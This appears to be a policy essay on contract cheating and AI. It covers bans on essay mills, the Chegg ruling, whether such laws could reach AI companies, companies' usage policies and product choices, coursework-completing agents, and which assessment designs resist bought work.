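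Cutting off payments should hurt essay mills more. A mill with twelve domains might use one payment account for all of them, and customers who don't trust a seller will want to pay through a company that can refund them. In March 2019 Damian Hinds, then the British education secretary, publicly urged PayPal to stop processing payments for essay mills. Without figures on how many accounts payment companies closed or how quickly sellers replaced them, it is impossible to judge how much this pressure achieved. Payment companies also have trouble telling a ghost-writer from a tutor from the transaction alone, and small sellers can ask for a bank transfer instead.

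### Where the sellers went

Sellers have turned to recruiting students in ways that website blocks don't stop. TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026) warned in February that people working for cheating services were approaching students on Australian campuses and collecting their contact details. Some sellers may have blackmailed former customers into recruiting other students.

*On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, 2026) describes how contract cheating companies reached a new economics student at the University of Sydney. A group in bright pink hats stopped him and asked him to scan a code, which took him to a WeChat group of more than 400 people. Accounts that had posed as classmates then offered him tutoring. The services for sale included leaked exam papers, at about A$200 to A$300 each, and hidden cameras. Adam Bridgeman, a senior official at the university, told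 Powers that such companies set up stalls in the streets and in a park outside the campus, and that the university has to patrol the area.

The cameras look like buttons and send pictures of the exam paper to someone outside, who passes answers back through an earpiece. According to SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026), sellers advertised the cameras on the Chinese platform Douyin with pictures of a University of Sydney economics exam taken that June. Renting the equipment cost the equivalent of A$626 to A$1,044. The university confirmed leaks from ten subjects, though Bridgeman said very few students were involved.

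Website blocks may have helped to push sellers into recruiting students in person, which takes more effort than waiting for them to find a website. But AI could have had the same effect by replacing the ordinary essay business, which gave sellers more reason to look for students who would pay for help in supervised exams. TEQSA first warned about direct approaches to students in April 2024, when the blocks and ChatGPT had both been around for well over a year, so the timing doesn't help to show which was responsible.

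Selling in person may also make it easier to blackmail the students who still buy, because a recruiter who meets a student on campus and joins a group chat learns more about them than someone selling through a website.

### Symbol or deterrent?

Amigud and Dawson argued in 2020 that bans on contract cheating were mainly symbolic. A critic quoted in SBS's *Crackdown on university cheats* likewise called website blocking a "symbolic gesture". Symbolic measures may still be useful, since some students may have thought of essay mills as an ordinary study service until they learned that the sellers were breaking the law.

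In the earlier inequality, a ban on sellers can raise the price of buying work, which includes the effort of finding a seller, and the student's moral discomfort. It doesn't directly change the risk of getting caught or the university's penalty. A block that takes ten minutes to get round adds effort worth perhaps a few pounds to a £250 purchase, so it should stop only students who were already close to not buying. Moral discomfort might rise by more, but most students already thought buying work was wrong.

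Supporters of bans have some evidence too. Education Career reported in 2022 that, according to the education minister, searches for cheating services had fallen by almost a quarter. TEQSA's *More cheating websites blocked* claimed a bigger effect after the first mass block, with Australian traffic to cheating services 50% lower from September to November 2022 than in the same months of 2021. ChatGPT can't explain that fall, because OpenAI released it on the last day of the period.

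The return to campus can explain at least part of the fall in visits. Sydney and Melbourne were still in lockdown when the 2021 period began, and many students who took assessments at home that year were back in classrooms in 2022. A fairer test would compare Australia with a country whose students used the same sites without blocks. Suppose visits fell by 50% in Australia and by 30% in Canada. Without the blocks, Australia might have kept 70% of its visits instead of 50%. The blocks would then account for a fall of about 29% (1 − 0.5/0.7), not 50%. Even this comparison would count only visits to known sites, so it would miss students who bought from the same company at a new web address.

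Chegg lost only a slightly larger share of its subscribers in Australia than worldwide. The comparison is rough, but any extra effect of the Australian lawsuit was probably small.

It is fair to call unenforced bans "symbolic", but the word is too harsh for Australia's. TEQSA probably made it harder for students to find an essay mill by accident or on impulse. It didn't drive sellers out of the country, as the stalls outside the University of Sydney show.

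### Why nobody has measured the effect on students

The best measure of a ban's success would be a fall in the number of students submitting bought work, but no study cleanly shows whether a ban achieved that. Few students admit to buying work, so a change is hard to detect. If a law cut the true admission rate from 2% to 1.5%, researchers would need to survey about 10,800 students before the law and another 10,800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The Australian survey by Bretag and colleagues was large enough, but most surveys are far smaller. Students might also become less willing to admit to buying once the trade is illegal, which would look the same as a fall in cheating.

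The timing of the laws makes their effects even harder to measure. Ireland passed its ban less than a year before the pandemic, Australia passed one during it, and England's took effect about five months before ChatGPT appeared. Surveys from before and after any of these laws would also reflect the effects of online exams or free AI. New Zealand's 2011 ban came before both, but researchers would need comparable student surveys from before and after it.

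Other countries are also an imperfect comparison. If an essay mill's owners close it because they fear Australian law, its Canadian customers lose their supplier too, so comparing the two countries would miss that part of the effect. Counts of proven cases are no better a measure, because governments tend to pass these laws while universities are also trying harder to catch students. Proven cases could therefore rise even if a law reduced cheating.

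Website blocking would be easier to study because TEQSA does it in batches. From a list of 60 sites, it could choose 30 at random to block immediately and leave the others for three months, then compare Australian visits to each group. Tracking new domains run by the same companies would show how much traffic had moved to them. TEQSA could also survey students anonymously, asking those who had looked for a seller whether a block stopped them, although this would still depend on their honesty. The agency plans to develop its work on commercial cheating further, according to Future Campus' *TEQSA Unveils Plans For Expanded Remit* (2026), so it may have the chance to run such a study.

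## Could the laws against essay mills apply to AI companies?

The English and Australian bans on essay mills don't require proof of what a seller intended, so their wording may also cover businesses the legislators weren't thinking about. A chatbot will write an essay on a set question, a company makes money from the chatbot, and the company's terms, like an essay mill's, may forbid students from handing the essay in.

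In *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, Gaumann and Veale compared the laws of six countries, including those of several American states. They considered only uses of AI that the assessment rules expressly forbid. They concluded that most of the laws would apply to services that advertise essays to students, and that the English and Australian laws could also apply to a general-purpose service such as ChatGPT.

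### How the laws differ

Some laws cover only finished or nearly finished work. They would apply to an essay generated from one prompt, but probably not to an outline or a draft that a student and a chatbot took turns writing. Other laws cover much more. Maryland bans the sale of help with "preparation, research, or writing", but only if the seller knows that the buyer will submit the paper largely unchanged. If the seller knows this, the ban would cover even a chatbot that suggests three books to read.

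The table gives Gaumann and Veale's reading of seven laws.

| Law | Help it covers | What the seller must have known or intended | Would it reach a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Finished assignments | Intended an unfair advantage | Unlikely |
| Ireland | All or part of an assignment | Intended an unfair advantage, except where someone takes the student's place | Unlikely |
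| Austria | A piece of work for another person to use in full or in part | Knew the purpose, or could tell from the circumstances | Possible but hard to prove |
| California | Work that a student could submit as it stands | Knew, or should have known, that a student would submit it | Possible but hard to prove |
| Maryland | Preparation, research or writing | Knew that the buyer would submit it largely unchanged | Possible but hard to prove |
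| Australia | A substantial part of an assessment task | Nothing, for the civil penalty | Arguably yes |
| England | All or part of an assignment | Nothing, but the seller can prove ignorance | Arguably yes |

A requirement to prove intent would probably protect AI companies because no employee deals with the student. Investigators can read an essay mill's emails and question its staff, but a chatbot answers automatically. Where sellers are also liable for what they should have known, the low price of AI helps the company too. Someone who pays hundreds of pounds for an essay on a set question probably means to submit it, but someone who pays next to nothing may be practising on last year's questions.

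Whether the student paid matters less. Gaumann and Veale point out that internet law has long treated free services funded by advertising as commercial. In early 2023, Colbran, Beer and Cowling thought that ChatGPT would escape the Australian law if students got it free for non-commercial purposes. That may be true of the criminal offence, but the civil provision that the regulator, TEQSA, used against Chegg has no such condition.

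Territory is a bigger obstacle, since most of the large AI companies are American. The Australian law applies to conduct abroad, but the English offence has to take place in England or Wales and concern a student at an English institution. Australia can also block websites, though blocking a general-purpose chatbot would cut off all its honest users and the businesses that rely on it. Gaumann and Veale think cooperation would work better, and mention that OpenAI stopped serving Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. A regulator needs some leverage to get such a response, and England has no regulator to enforce its ban, so police and prosecutors would have to take up the case.

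### Services built on someone else's model

In October 2023 Gaumann and Veale looked for AI services aimed at students. They searched for terms such as "coursework" and "dissertation" in search engines and in the advertisement archives that EU law requires large platforms to publish. The services they found fell into three overlapping groups.

The first group wrote essays. One service described itself as perfect for pupils taking GCSEs and A-levels, the English school exams usually taken at 16 and 18, and charged $3.99 a month for its premium version. The second group disguised AI text. One company charged $100 a year to let students rewrite their text and run it through a commercial plagiarism checker before their university did. Another promised a refund if a detector flagged the text. The third group added genuine references, and one service found works to cite in essays that students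 had already generated. A Singaporean company described its product on its website as a tool for summarising meetings, but its advertisements offered an essay in 20 minutes.

The survey was a search for examples, so it doesn't show how many students used these services. The essay-writing and disguise services didn't forbid customers to submit the results, whereas an earlier study had found disclaimers forbidding this on all 26 essay mill sites it examined. The new sellers may not have realised that they were in the same legal position as essay mills.

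Most of the services appeared to be "wrappers", which send a student's prompt, perhaps with added instructions, to another company's model and display the reply. A student could get much the same result by typing the prompt and those instructions into a general chatbot. One site looked to the researchers like the work of a single person.

If an essay site commits an offence by supplying an essay that another company's model wrote, it isn't obvious why that company doesn't commit one too. A court could look at what each company tells its customers, but that comes close to asking about intent, which recent laws avoid because essay mills lie about theirs. Gaumann and Veale doubt that the model company would be the first target unless it knew what the site was doing.

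Essay-writing sites are easier to distinguish from general-purpose AI by their advertising. Advertising a cheating service to students is a separate offence in England, and a site that promises an essay in 20 minutes is describing such a service. Gaumann and Veale argue that if general-purpose AI counts as a cheating service, the ban would cover its advertisements too, however the company worded them. They also think platforms such as Google and Meta could be liable for refusing to remove illegal advertisements.

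The text of the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* seems narrower on both points. A person "advertises" only if they arrange an advertisement that offers to complete students' assignments or presents that person as able to do so. An advertisement for a chatbot that plans holidays doesn't obviously do that. A platform doesn't offer the service just by selling advertising space, although it might still be liable for helping the advertiser break the law.

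### One prompt under English law

Suppose that a student at an English university pays a monthly fee for a chatbot. Her course bans AI. She pastes in the assignment brief, asks for 2,000 words and submits the reply unchanged. To convict the company that runs the chatbot, a court would have to be sure of four things:

1. She had to complete the assignment personally. Under the Act, "personally" includes any help that the assignment allows, so the lecturer's ban is essential. If the lecturer had allowed chatbots, the company would have committed no offence.
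2. The company completed all or part of the assignment for her. This includes giving her material she could use in it, if the material was prepared in connection with the assignment or has not been published generally. The reply seems to meet both conditions, because the chatbot generated it from her brief and nobody else has seen it. According to the government's explanatory notes on *Part 4* of the Act, the provider need not even know about the assignment. Nothing in the definition requires a human writer.
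3. The company acted in the course of business. It did, and the same would probably be true if she had a free account, since this test doesn't ask whether the student paid.
4. The offence took place in England or Wales. If the company and its computers are in California, the court would have to decide whether it provided the service there or on the student's screen in Leeds.

The company would still have a defence if it could prove that it didn't know, and with reasonable diligence couldn't have known, that she might use the reply in the assignment, that she had to do the assignment personally, or that the rules forbade this kind of help. Proving any one of these appears to be enough. A standard term in which she promised not to cheat would not be sufficient evidence by itself.

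The outcome may depend on what the student entered. If she typed only "Discuss the causes of the First World War in 2,000 words", the company could say that the request might have come from anyone. If she pasted the whole brief, including a module code, a deadline, the share of the final mark and a line forbidding AI, the prompt contained the information the company needed to know that the work was assessed and that AI was not allowed.

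No employee would have read that prompt, so the court would also have to decide whether reasonable diligence includes checking prompts automatically. Chegg trained its experts to look for words such as "exam" and "quiz", and a language model can easily do the same. As models get better at recognising assignments, it will be harder for a company to argue that it couldn't have known.

This defence is much more useful to an AI company than to an essay mill, which can hardly claim not to know that its customers are students with assignments. A chatbot company usually does not know whether a user is one.

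If the company lost, the court could fine it and could also convict a director whose neglect had led to the offence. The student would commit no crime merely by using the service, but her university could still punish her.

### Is a model's answer "work"?

In the Chegg case, the Federal Court of Australia read "work" in the Australian definition as "the intellectual labour performed by the relevant person". When a chatbot answers a question, no person does that labour, so it is unclear whether a court would count its output as work.

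An AI company could make several arguments that these laws don't apply to it. Its engineers worked on the model, not the student's assignment, and both sides in the Chegg case accepted that the provider's work must be closely connected with the student's task. A model also isn't a person, so it apparently can't be the company's agent or a third party, as Chegg's experts were. The court's alternative reading, on which "work" means a finished answer, may not settle the matter, because the parties described that answer as the product of a person's labour.

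TEQSA could reply that the judge chose "intellectual labour" to keep the law broad. He warned that too narrow a reading would make the ban much less useful. On this view, a company undertakes the student's work when it runs a system that does the work, just as it would if it hired someone. The harm Parliament was worried about, graduates who lack the skills their degrees certify, is the same in both cases.

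The company's argument is closer to the judge's wording, but TEQSA's is closer to his reasoning. Neither side in the Chegg case had reason to raise the point, and another court could choose a different definition. If the company's argument won, a homework-help site that paid a person to answer an exam question could face a penalty, while a site that had a model write the same answer would not. Sellers would then have a legal as well as a financial reason to replace their writers with AI.

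### What regulators and legislators have done

No regulator or prosecutor is known to have used a cheating-services law against a general-purpose AI company. In Times Higher Education's *Chegg fined by Australian court for facilitating cheating* (2026), Phillip Dawson of Deakin University said the Chegg judgment had "symbolic relevance" and might discourage other companies from presenting cheating as study support. He also said generative AI was now the major threat.

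TEQSA has treated AI mainly as a problem for universities to solve through assessment. TEQSA (2023) told a parliamentary inquiry that degrees would be at risk unless universities transformed how they assess students, and that rules on AI in education should fit in with broader AI regulation. Future Campus' *TEQSA tackles AI* called this an apparent switch from the agency's policy of getting essay mills' websites blocked. TEQSA also puts responsibility on students, warning them that using AI against their institution's rules can lead to a finding of misconduct. In one of its alerts about essay mills, TEQSA says ChatGPT may be changing how the illegal sellers behave, but doesn't treat it as one of them.

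The law hasn't changed to settle the question. Parliament had not amended the English offence by January 2026. According to Norton's *TEQSA reform legislation* (2026), the Australian government introduced a bill in late November 2026 that would change TEQSA's powers and penalties. But the plans in the Australian Department of Education's *Strengthening TEQSA’s Powers* concern universities that fail to meet national standards, and they don't mention cheating services or AI companies.

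Legislators elsewhere may make AI companies liable for other reasons. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. His campaign follows a mass shooting and has nothing to do with coursework. But selling essays to students is a minor crime in Florida, so a broadly worded law might raise the question there too.

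### Should AI companies be liable?

One argument for liability is that it would treat sellers alike. A freelancer in London who writes a single essay for an essay mill commits an offence, while a company whose model writes thousands of them has faced no case. Liability would also give AI companies a reason to look for assignments that students paste into their prompts, which they could probably do more easily than lecturers can detect the finished essays.

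Gaumann and Veale add that if courts don't clarify the law, platforms will do so in practice when they decide which services to remove. A company that sells AI has an interest in a definition that excludes its own products.

The main argument against liability is that these products have many honest uses. Colbran and colleagues warn that regulating such tools would put TEQSA at odds with the wider community. An AI company also doesn't know each course's rules, so a cautious one might refuse anything that looked like coursework, even when the lecturer had allowed AI.

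Gaumann and Veale doubt that making AI companies liable would deter students anyway. A ban on essay mills marks the sellers as criminals, but governments trying to attract investment from AI companies are unlikely to treat those companies as criminals.

These are good arguments against making a company liable for every forbidden essay its model writes. They are much weaker as a defense of a company that advertises essays to students, or that keeps supplying an essay site after a regulator has identified it. A simple requirement to prove intent would protect the general-purpose companies, but it would also let essay mills use their disclaimers to avoid liability again.

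Gaumann and Veale's solution is a "safe harbour", which would exempt a general-purpose AI company from the essay mill laws if it met certain conditions. One possible condition is watermarking. Under another, universities would send their exam questions securely to AI companies, which would keep their models' answers to those questions for a limited time. A university could then check students' submissions against the stored answers. This would give a misconduct panel a source text to compare with the essay, which it rarely has in AI cases. But companies would have to store many students' conversations, and a student who reworded the question might not be caught.

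A third condition would help regulators trace the wrappers. A regulator who found an AI essay site would enter an unusual test question there and ask the AI companies to watch for it. The company that received the question could then identify the site's account and close it. This seems the most practical of the three conditions, because it doesn't involve monitoring every student and targets businesses that existing laws probably cover. But it works only while the site depends on another company's model, and Gaumann and Veale expect the more sophisticated essay mills to run open models on their own servers.

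## What can AI companies' own rules and product choices do?

AI companies can act before a court decides what the essay mill laws cover. They can forbid cheating in their terms of use and build products that won't help with it. Some have forbidden it, but the best-known chatbots still write essays on request. There is little evidence that anything companies have done so far has reduced cheating.

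### The written rules

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) with two policies from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Alibaba's English-language *Usage Policy* covers its AI products in general, while its *使用政策* (2025) covers the Chinese-language Qwen service.

| Policy | Rule on academic dishonesty | Penalties listed |
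|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans any use for "academic dishonesty" | Loss of access, or other penalties |
| Anthropic | Bans plagiarism and submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution" | Warning, limits on use, suspension or termination |
| Google | None; bans deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created AI content | None |
| Alibaba (English) | Bans academic dishonesty, including "ghostwriting, cheating on exams, data fabrication" | Warning, removal of content, account restrictions or legal action |
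| Alibaba (Chinese) | None; discourages passing AI content off as entirely human | Suspension or refusal of access |

Anthropic has changed its wording the most. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) and *Usage Policy* (2024) both banned "academic dishonesty" by name. Under the current version, whether a use is allowed depends on whether the user had permission or gave credit. That version has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The new wording suits coursework better, because a student whose lecturer allows AI breaks no rule. But it is unclear whether a student breaks the rule by using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and crediting it in a course that bans AI.

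OpenAI has banned academic dishonesty since at least March 2024, when Campbell Law Observer's *Academic Theft* (2024) described the rule. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* and the current version both use the term "academic dishonesty" without defining it. OpenAI is much more specific about training rival models. Its October 2026 revision bars customers from using its models to produce labels, scores, rankings or grading rubrics for that purpose.

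Google's nearest rule fits coursework poorly because a student who hands in an essay from its Gemini chatbot might argue that they never made any claim about who wrote it, although many universities require a signed declaration of authorship. When Google last rewrote the policy, it said that it had added no new rules and would enforce the existing ones as before. The *Terms of Use* (2026) of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, don't list academic dishonesty as a prohibited use either, though users must label any AI output they publish. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI companies' terms from a researcher's point of view and also found that they varied widely in strictness.

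### A rule that nobody checks

Essay mills have rules against cheating too, such as the disclaimers that a 2017 study found on all 26 sites it examined. An AI company's ban is more believable, since most of its customers aren't buying coursework. But with either service, students accept terms they probably haven't read, ask for an essay and receive one.

If an AI company doesn't check whether students follow its rule, the rule leaves the price in the earlier inequality at zero and the risk of getting caught unchanged. It could increase the moral discomfort of a student who reads it, but that student has presumably already ignored a similar rule from the university. Chegg's honour code didn't even stop the company's own experts from answering assessed work.

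Enforcing the rule would be difficult. According to its *Model Governance*, Alibaba relies on automated checks, human review and user reports to enforce its rules for Qwen. User reports may help with harassment, where a victim can complain, but when a student gets an essay from a chatbot, the only user who knows about it is the student.

The bans are more useful against businesses. An AI company that finds an essay-writing site running on its model can close the account for breach of contract, whether or not the site has committed a crime. OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, which gave it a chance to notice such sites in advance. It dropped that requirement on 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and said it would monitor for violations instead. Since November 2026 it has again required approval for services that give other people direct access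 to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their own features. Most essay-writing sites would probably be exempt.

OpenAI's advice to teachers puts little emphasis on the company's own ban. *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* warns that such cases may break OpenAI's terms of use, but the term it then cites is the minimum age of 13, with parental permission required until 18. OpenAI also encourages educators to research the policies that schools and universities have adopted.

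### Refusing to write the essay

Reporters for The New York Times asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly to write papers for students, and none of them refused. *Six Words and a Login*, by rawveg, summarises the results, which the newspaper published on 10 August 2026. Since these products don't refuse, researchers can't use them to measure how refusals affect cheating.

To refuse only requests to cheat, a company would have to know that the student will submit the work for credit and that the course forbids this use of AI. The prompt often shows that the work is for credit, but it usually doesn't show what the course allows. Rules differ between courses, and California State University San Marcos's *Academic Integrity and AI* warns students that even brainstorming with AI can be a violation without permission.

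Better technology for recognising assignments wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that 1,000 prompts contain an assignment and that lecturers have allowed AI for 600 of them. A program that recognised and refused 90% of assignments would refuse 540 permitted requests and 360 forbidden ones. A program that recognised every assignment would refuse all 1,000, and 60% of its refusals would still be wrong. It would also refuse people practising on old exam questions and teachers who want a sample answer to show a class.

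Students refused by one company's model could easily switch to another. Suppose one company supplies 60% of the AI text that students use to cheat. If it refused every forbidden request and nine in ten of those students switched to another model, cheating with AI would fall by only 6%. The company would also lose many of its honest student customers, which gives it a strong reason not to be the first to refuse. An agreement among all the large companies would work better, but students could still download an open model or retype the question so that it no longer looked like an assignment.

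A narrower refusal seems more promising. Lecturers sometimes state in the assignment brief that students may not use AI, and many students paste in the whole brief. When the pasted brief bans AI, a chatbot could decline, or point out the ban and ask whether the student has permission. This would require no information beyond the prompt and would inconvenience few honest users apart from lecturers testing their own assignments.

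A student could avoid the reminder by deleting one line from the brief. But Newton argued that payment makes contract cheating deliberate and planned, and deleting the line would also be a deliberate act. The reminder is most likely to stop students who started with a spelling check and moved on to something worse, or who hadn't noticed the ban. An AI company could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of the users who paste in such a brief and comparing how many in each half go on to get a complete essay. It would also have to find out how many had moved to a rival, perhaps by surveying a sample from each half.

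### Study modes

In a study mode, a chatbot asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all introduced versions in 2025. A company can offer one without knowing anything about the course, and if the mode is optional, it doesn't wrongly block anyone. But an optional mode can't stop students who want an essay, since they can switch it off and ask the same chatbot for one.

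A university could prevent students from turning off the study mode in the accounts it provides. That would stop some casual cheating on those accounts, but students could open their own free accounts in a minute or two.

There is better evidence that hints protect learning. In the randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse in exams without it, but those who used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help largely avoided this fall. The trial measured learning in lessons where the researchers had chosen the tool, so it can't show which tool students would choose at home the night before a deadline.

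Study modes might reduce cheating by helping students who would otherwise cheat because they were stuck. In the Australian survey by Bretag and colleagues, students who had cheated were less likely to say that lecturers made sure they understood their assignments. A study mode that can explain an assignment at any hour could help some of them. It would do little for students who understand the assignment but don't want to spend hours on it.

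Researchers could test a study mode fairly by making it the default for a random half of a university's accounts and comparing how both groups did on supervised work. Comparing students who use the mode with those who don't would be misleading, since the ones who turn it on are probably the ones who want to learn. Researchers would also need to ask students about the other chatbots they used.

### Switching off during exams

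Chinese companies took a much blunter approach in June 2025, during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising photographs during exam hours. A candidate who had smuggled in a phone could not photograph a question and get an answer from those apps. When users asked why, the chatbots replied that it was to keep the exams fair.

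Alibaba did this, but the Chinese policy it issued for Qwen six months later has no rule against academic cheating. A company's terms can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

The companies needed only the public exam timetable, and didn't have to know who was cheating or what any lecturer allowed. They also blocked everyone else in the country who wanted to use the function, for instance to identify a plant or read a label, but only for a few hours on a few days. Switching to another app would have been harder than usual, because several popular apps had restricted the same function at once, and a candidate in a supervised hall has little time to find one that still works or to type out a long problem.

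It is unclear whether restricting the apps during the gaokao reduced cheating. The exam already has invigilators and bans phones, so few candidates could have used a chatbot anyway, and a low number of cases would be weak evidence that the restriction worked. The restriction also doesn't stop candidates from using a hidden camera to send questions to a person outside, like the cameras sellers advertised to students in Sydney.

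Coursework has no national timetable. Universities set deadlines throughout the year, and students work on an essay for days or weeks, so a company would have to keep the function switched off almost permanently. Take-home exams are a closer match because they have fixed hours. If universities sent AI companies their questions in advance, as Gaumann and Veale suggested for a different purpose, the companies could refuse to answer those questions until the exam ended. This would affect far fewer honest users, but someone would have to keep the questions secret, and a student could still use an open model.

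### Agents that take the whole course

An AI agent is a model that can operate software for its user, for example by clicking and typing in a web browser. On a university's course site, it can watch recorded lectures, take quizzes, write essays and post in the discussion forum under the student's name. In one widely shared demonstration, an agent in Perplexity's browser, Comet, finished an assignment on the teaching site Coursera in 16 seconds. Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University, said AI could successfully complete a semester-long course in about two hours, according to Jewish World Review.

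Some developers have built agents specifically for coursework. Early in 2026, Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent that logs in to Canvas, a widely used course platform. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reproduces part of Inside Higher Ed's report on it. That autumn, a Wyoming start-up called Eldorado Ignition began recruiting students for a similar product, Silent Student, under the slogan "Your nights, back".

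According to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026), a student logs in to their university account through the Silent Student app and picks a course. The agent then finds the assignments and fills in the answers. It can also write essays on Canvas and submit them once the student approves. In the company's demonstration, it completed a mock assignment in three minutes and 33 seconds and got all eight marked items right. The seller chose the mock assignment, so this is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a real course. But one of the questions involved reading a chemistry graph. In the ALEKS mathematics data, students couldn't easily hand graph problems over to a chatbot, and that protection is probably disappearing.

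The nearest equivalent to Silent Student in contract cheating is paying a stranger to take the course. The company that got an A for Joey Sanchez, the invented student at Western Carolina University, charged $917 for ten weeks. Silent Student costs $11.99 a month for one or two subjects and $49.99 a month with no limit, so three months of the cheaper plan would cost about $36. It also brings back one of the risks of contract cheating, because the student gives a company their name and university login.

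AI agents threaten a large part of American higher education. Phil Hill's analysis, cited by rawveg, found that 26.5% of US higher education students took all their courses remotely in autumn 2024 and about 55% took at least one online course.

The New York Times found that the large AI companies did nothing to keep their agents out of Canvas, Blackboard and similar platforms, according to *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The companies also didn't agree to educators' request that agents identify themselves on these platforms. Perplexity told the newspaper that this "would put the student's privacy and security at risk".

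Perplexity's objection is weak as it stands. The student has already logged in under their own name, so a label showing that software is doing the clicking wouldn't reveal who they are. It could reveal other things, such as a disability that makes a mouse hard to use, and a university would need to allow for that. An AI company may also worry that shops and other websites would use the same label to block its agents.

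Makers of course software can't easily solve the problem without the AI companies' help. An AI agent works from the student's own account, sometimes on the student's computer, and can move at a pace believable for a person. Blocking all automation would also block useful tools, including the agent Canvas offers instructors for chores such as organising modules and moving due dates. If agents identified themselves, the platform could let them fetch a reading list but not open a quiz.

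An AI company needs less information to stop an agent from taking a quiz than to refuse an essay request. The page shows that the agent is in a student's Canvas account and that a button submits answers for a mark. Few lecturers would let software take a quiz for a student, so the company would rarely have to guess whether this was allowed. In May 2026, Queen's University in Canada announced that handing a whole assignment to AI counts as ghostwriting, even in courses that permit AI. If most universities adopted that rule, a company could block the submission of complete assignments without knowing anything about individual courses.

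Either block would affect some honest users. Blocking agents from the whole platform would stop students from using one to list their deadlines and lecturers from using one to set up a course. Blocking them only from submitting student work would affect far fewer people, mainly students who need an agent to operate the page because of a disability.

Students could again switch to other tools. Mark Watkins, who directs an AI lab at the University of Mississippi, wrote that "anyone can now build a cheating tool using AI", and a small seller has no reason to label or restrict its agent. Phillip Dawson, the assessment researcher, said he wasn't sure that universities could block services like Silent Student. But if the large companies blocked their own agents, a student would have to find a specialised seller, pay it and trust it with a password. Free chatbots removed obstacles of this kind.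 The obstacles would be lower than those to using an essay mill, but they would probably stop some students who now need only type one sentence into a browser they already have.

AI companies could also close the accounts of specialised sellers whose products run on their models. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems, and it forbids impersonating real people to mislead others. An agent that posts in a class discussion as if it were the student seems to break that rule. As with essays, the company can enforce the rule only if it finds out.

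### Whose job is it?

When the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo asked the makers of Silent Student about cheating, they said that many assignments take hours and teach little, that students were already using AI for them, and that "the final responsibility lies with the students". They had also just changed their terms to let them close the accounts of professors and teaching assistants without notice. They would have less reason to keep teachers from seeing the product if they thought it was legitimate.

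The general-purpose companies have a better argument for leaving the matter to institutions. Universities decide what counts as cheating, know which uses each course allows and can change how they assess students. OpenAI can't know a course's rules unless someone tells it. It also says its own rules don't replace the professional duties and ethical obligations that should guide people's use of AI. Enforcing every lecturer's rules would require AI companies to examine students' private conversations much more closely, which many universities would oppose.

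Educators reply that the companies are asking them to police something they can't see. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, told The New York Times that she had wondered whether she was interacting only with robots. Another critic, at California State University, said she had received no guidance on discouraging students from using AI, but plenty of opportunities to learn to use it. The year before, her university system had signed a multimillion-dollar contract with OpenAI.

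Each side is right about a different kind of cheating. When a student asks AI for an essay, or for help with one, the lecturer knows the rule and the company usually doesn't, so it makes sense for the university to take the lead. When an agent takes a quiz, the company can tell what its software is doing, but the lecturer sees only what looks like a student logging in and answering the questions. Individual lecturers have asked, without success, for agents to identify themselves, but a university system that spends millions on an AI product could make this a condition of the contract.

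## Which kinds of assessment resist bought work, and do they resist AI?

Universities can change their assessments without waiting for courts or AI companies. Before ChatGPT, many experts advised lecturers to prevent contract cheating by setting tasks that a stranger couldn't do well. The Australian Government Office for Learning and Teaching funded research on the idea because "no evidence for its efficacy existed". The researchers, led by Tracey Bretag and Rowena Harper, found that some tasks seemed safer than others but none was safe. Chatbots have little trouble with most of the features that made tasks awkward for paid writers.

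### The tasks students thought safest

Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Contract cheating and assessment design*, drew on the same survey of 14,086 Australian students that supplied the earlier figures on how many cheat. They asked students how likely contract cheating was in different kinds of assessment. Four kinds came out as the least likely:

- tasks that students do in class
- personalised tasks, which differ for each student
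- vivas, in which students explain their written work aloud
- reflections on a practicum, which is a work placement such as a student nurse's weeks on a ward.

Students were more suspicious of other tasks, according to Taylor & Francis' *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*.

| Kind of task | Students who thought contract cheating likely |
|---|---|
| Counts for a large share of the mark, or has a short deadline | About a third |
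| Needs research, analysis and thinking skills | 19% |
| Has no right or wrong answer | 15% |
| Brings together important knowledge and skills | 14% |
| Develops skills for a profession | 10% |

The result for short deadlines contradicts the common advice that they leave students too little time to find a writer. A short deadline also gives a struggling student less time to do the work honestly.

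The 1,147 staff in the survey set the four safest kinds of task least often. Staff who felt their university supported teaching well set them more often. Workload probably explains much of this, since one essay question can be set for 20 students or 200, while a viva takes staff time for every student.

These opinions are weak evidence of what students buy. Only about 2% of the students had obtained an assignment to submit, so most were guessing what other people would do. Lecturers rarely set vivas, so few students would have heard of anyone cheating in one. Students who had cheated thought cheating more likely in every kind of task, as did those who spoke a language other than English at home. This suggests that the answers partly reflect students' general outlook. The researchers saw no clear causal link between a task's design and contract cheating.

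### Realistic tasks sell too

Experts particularly recommended "authentic" assessment, meaning tasks that resemble the work graduates will do, such as writing a marketing plan for a real company. In 2020 Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues tested this advice on 221 orders placed with custom-writing websites and 198 tasks in which universities had detected contract cheating. They rated each task on five features of authenticity, including its complexity and its impact on the real world. Students routinely outsourced tasks with none, some and all five of the features.

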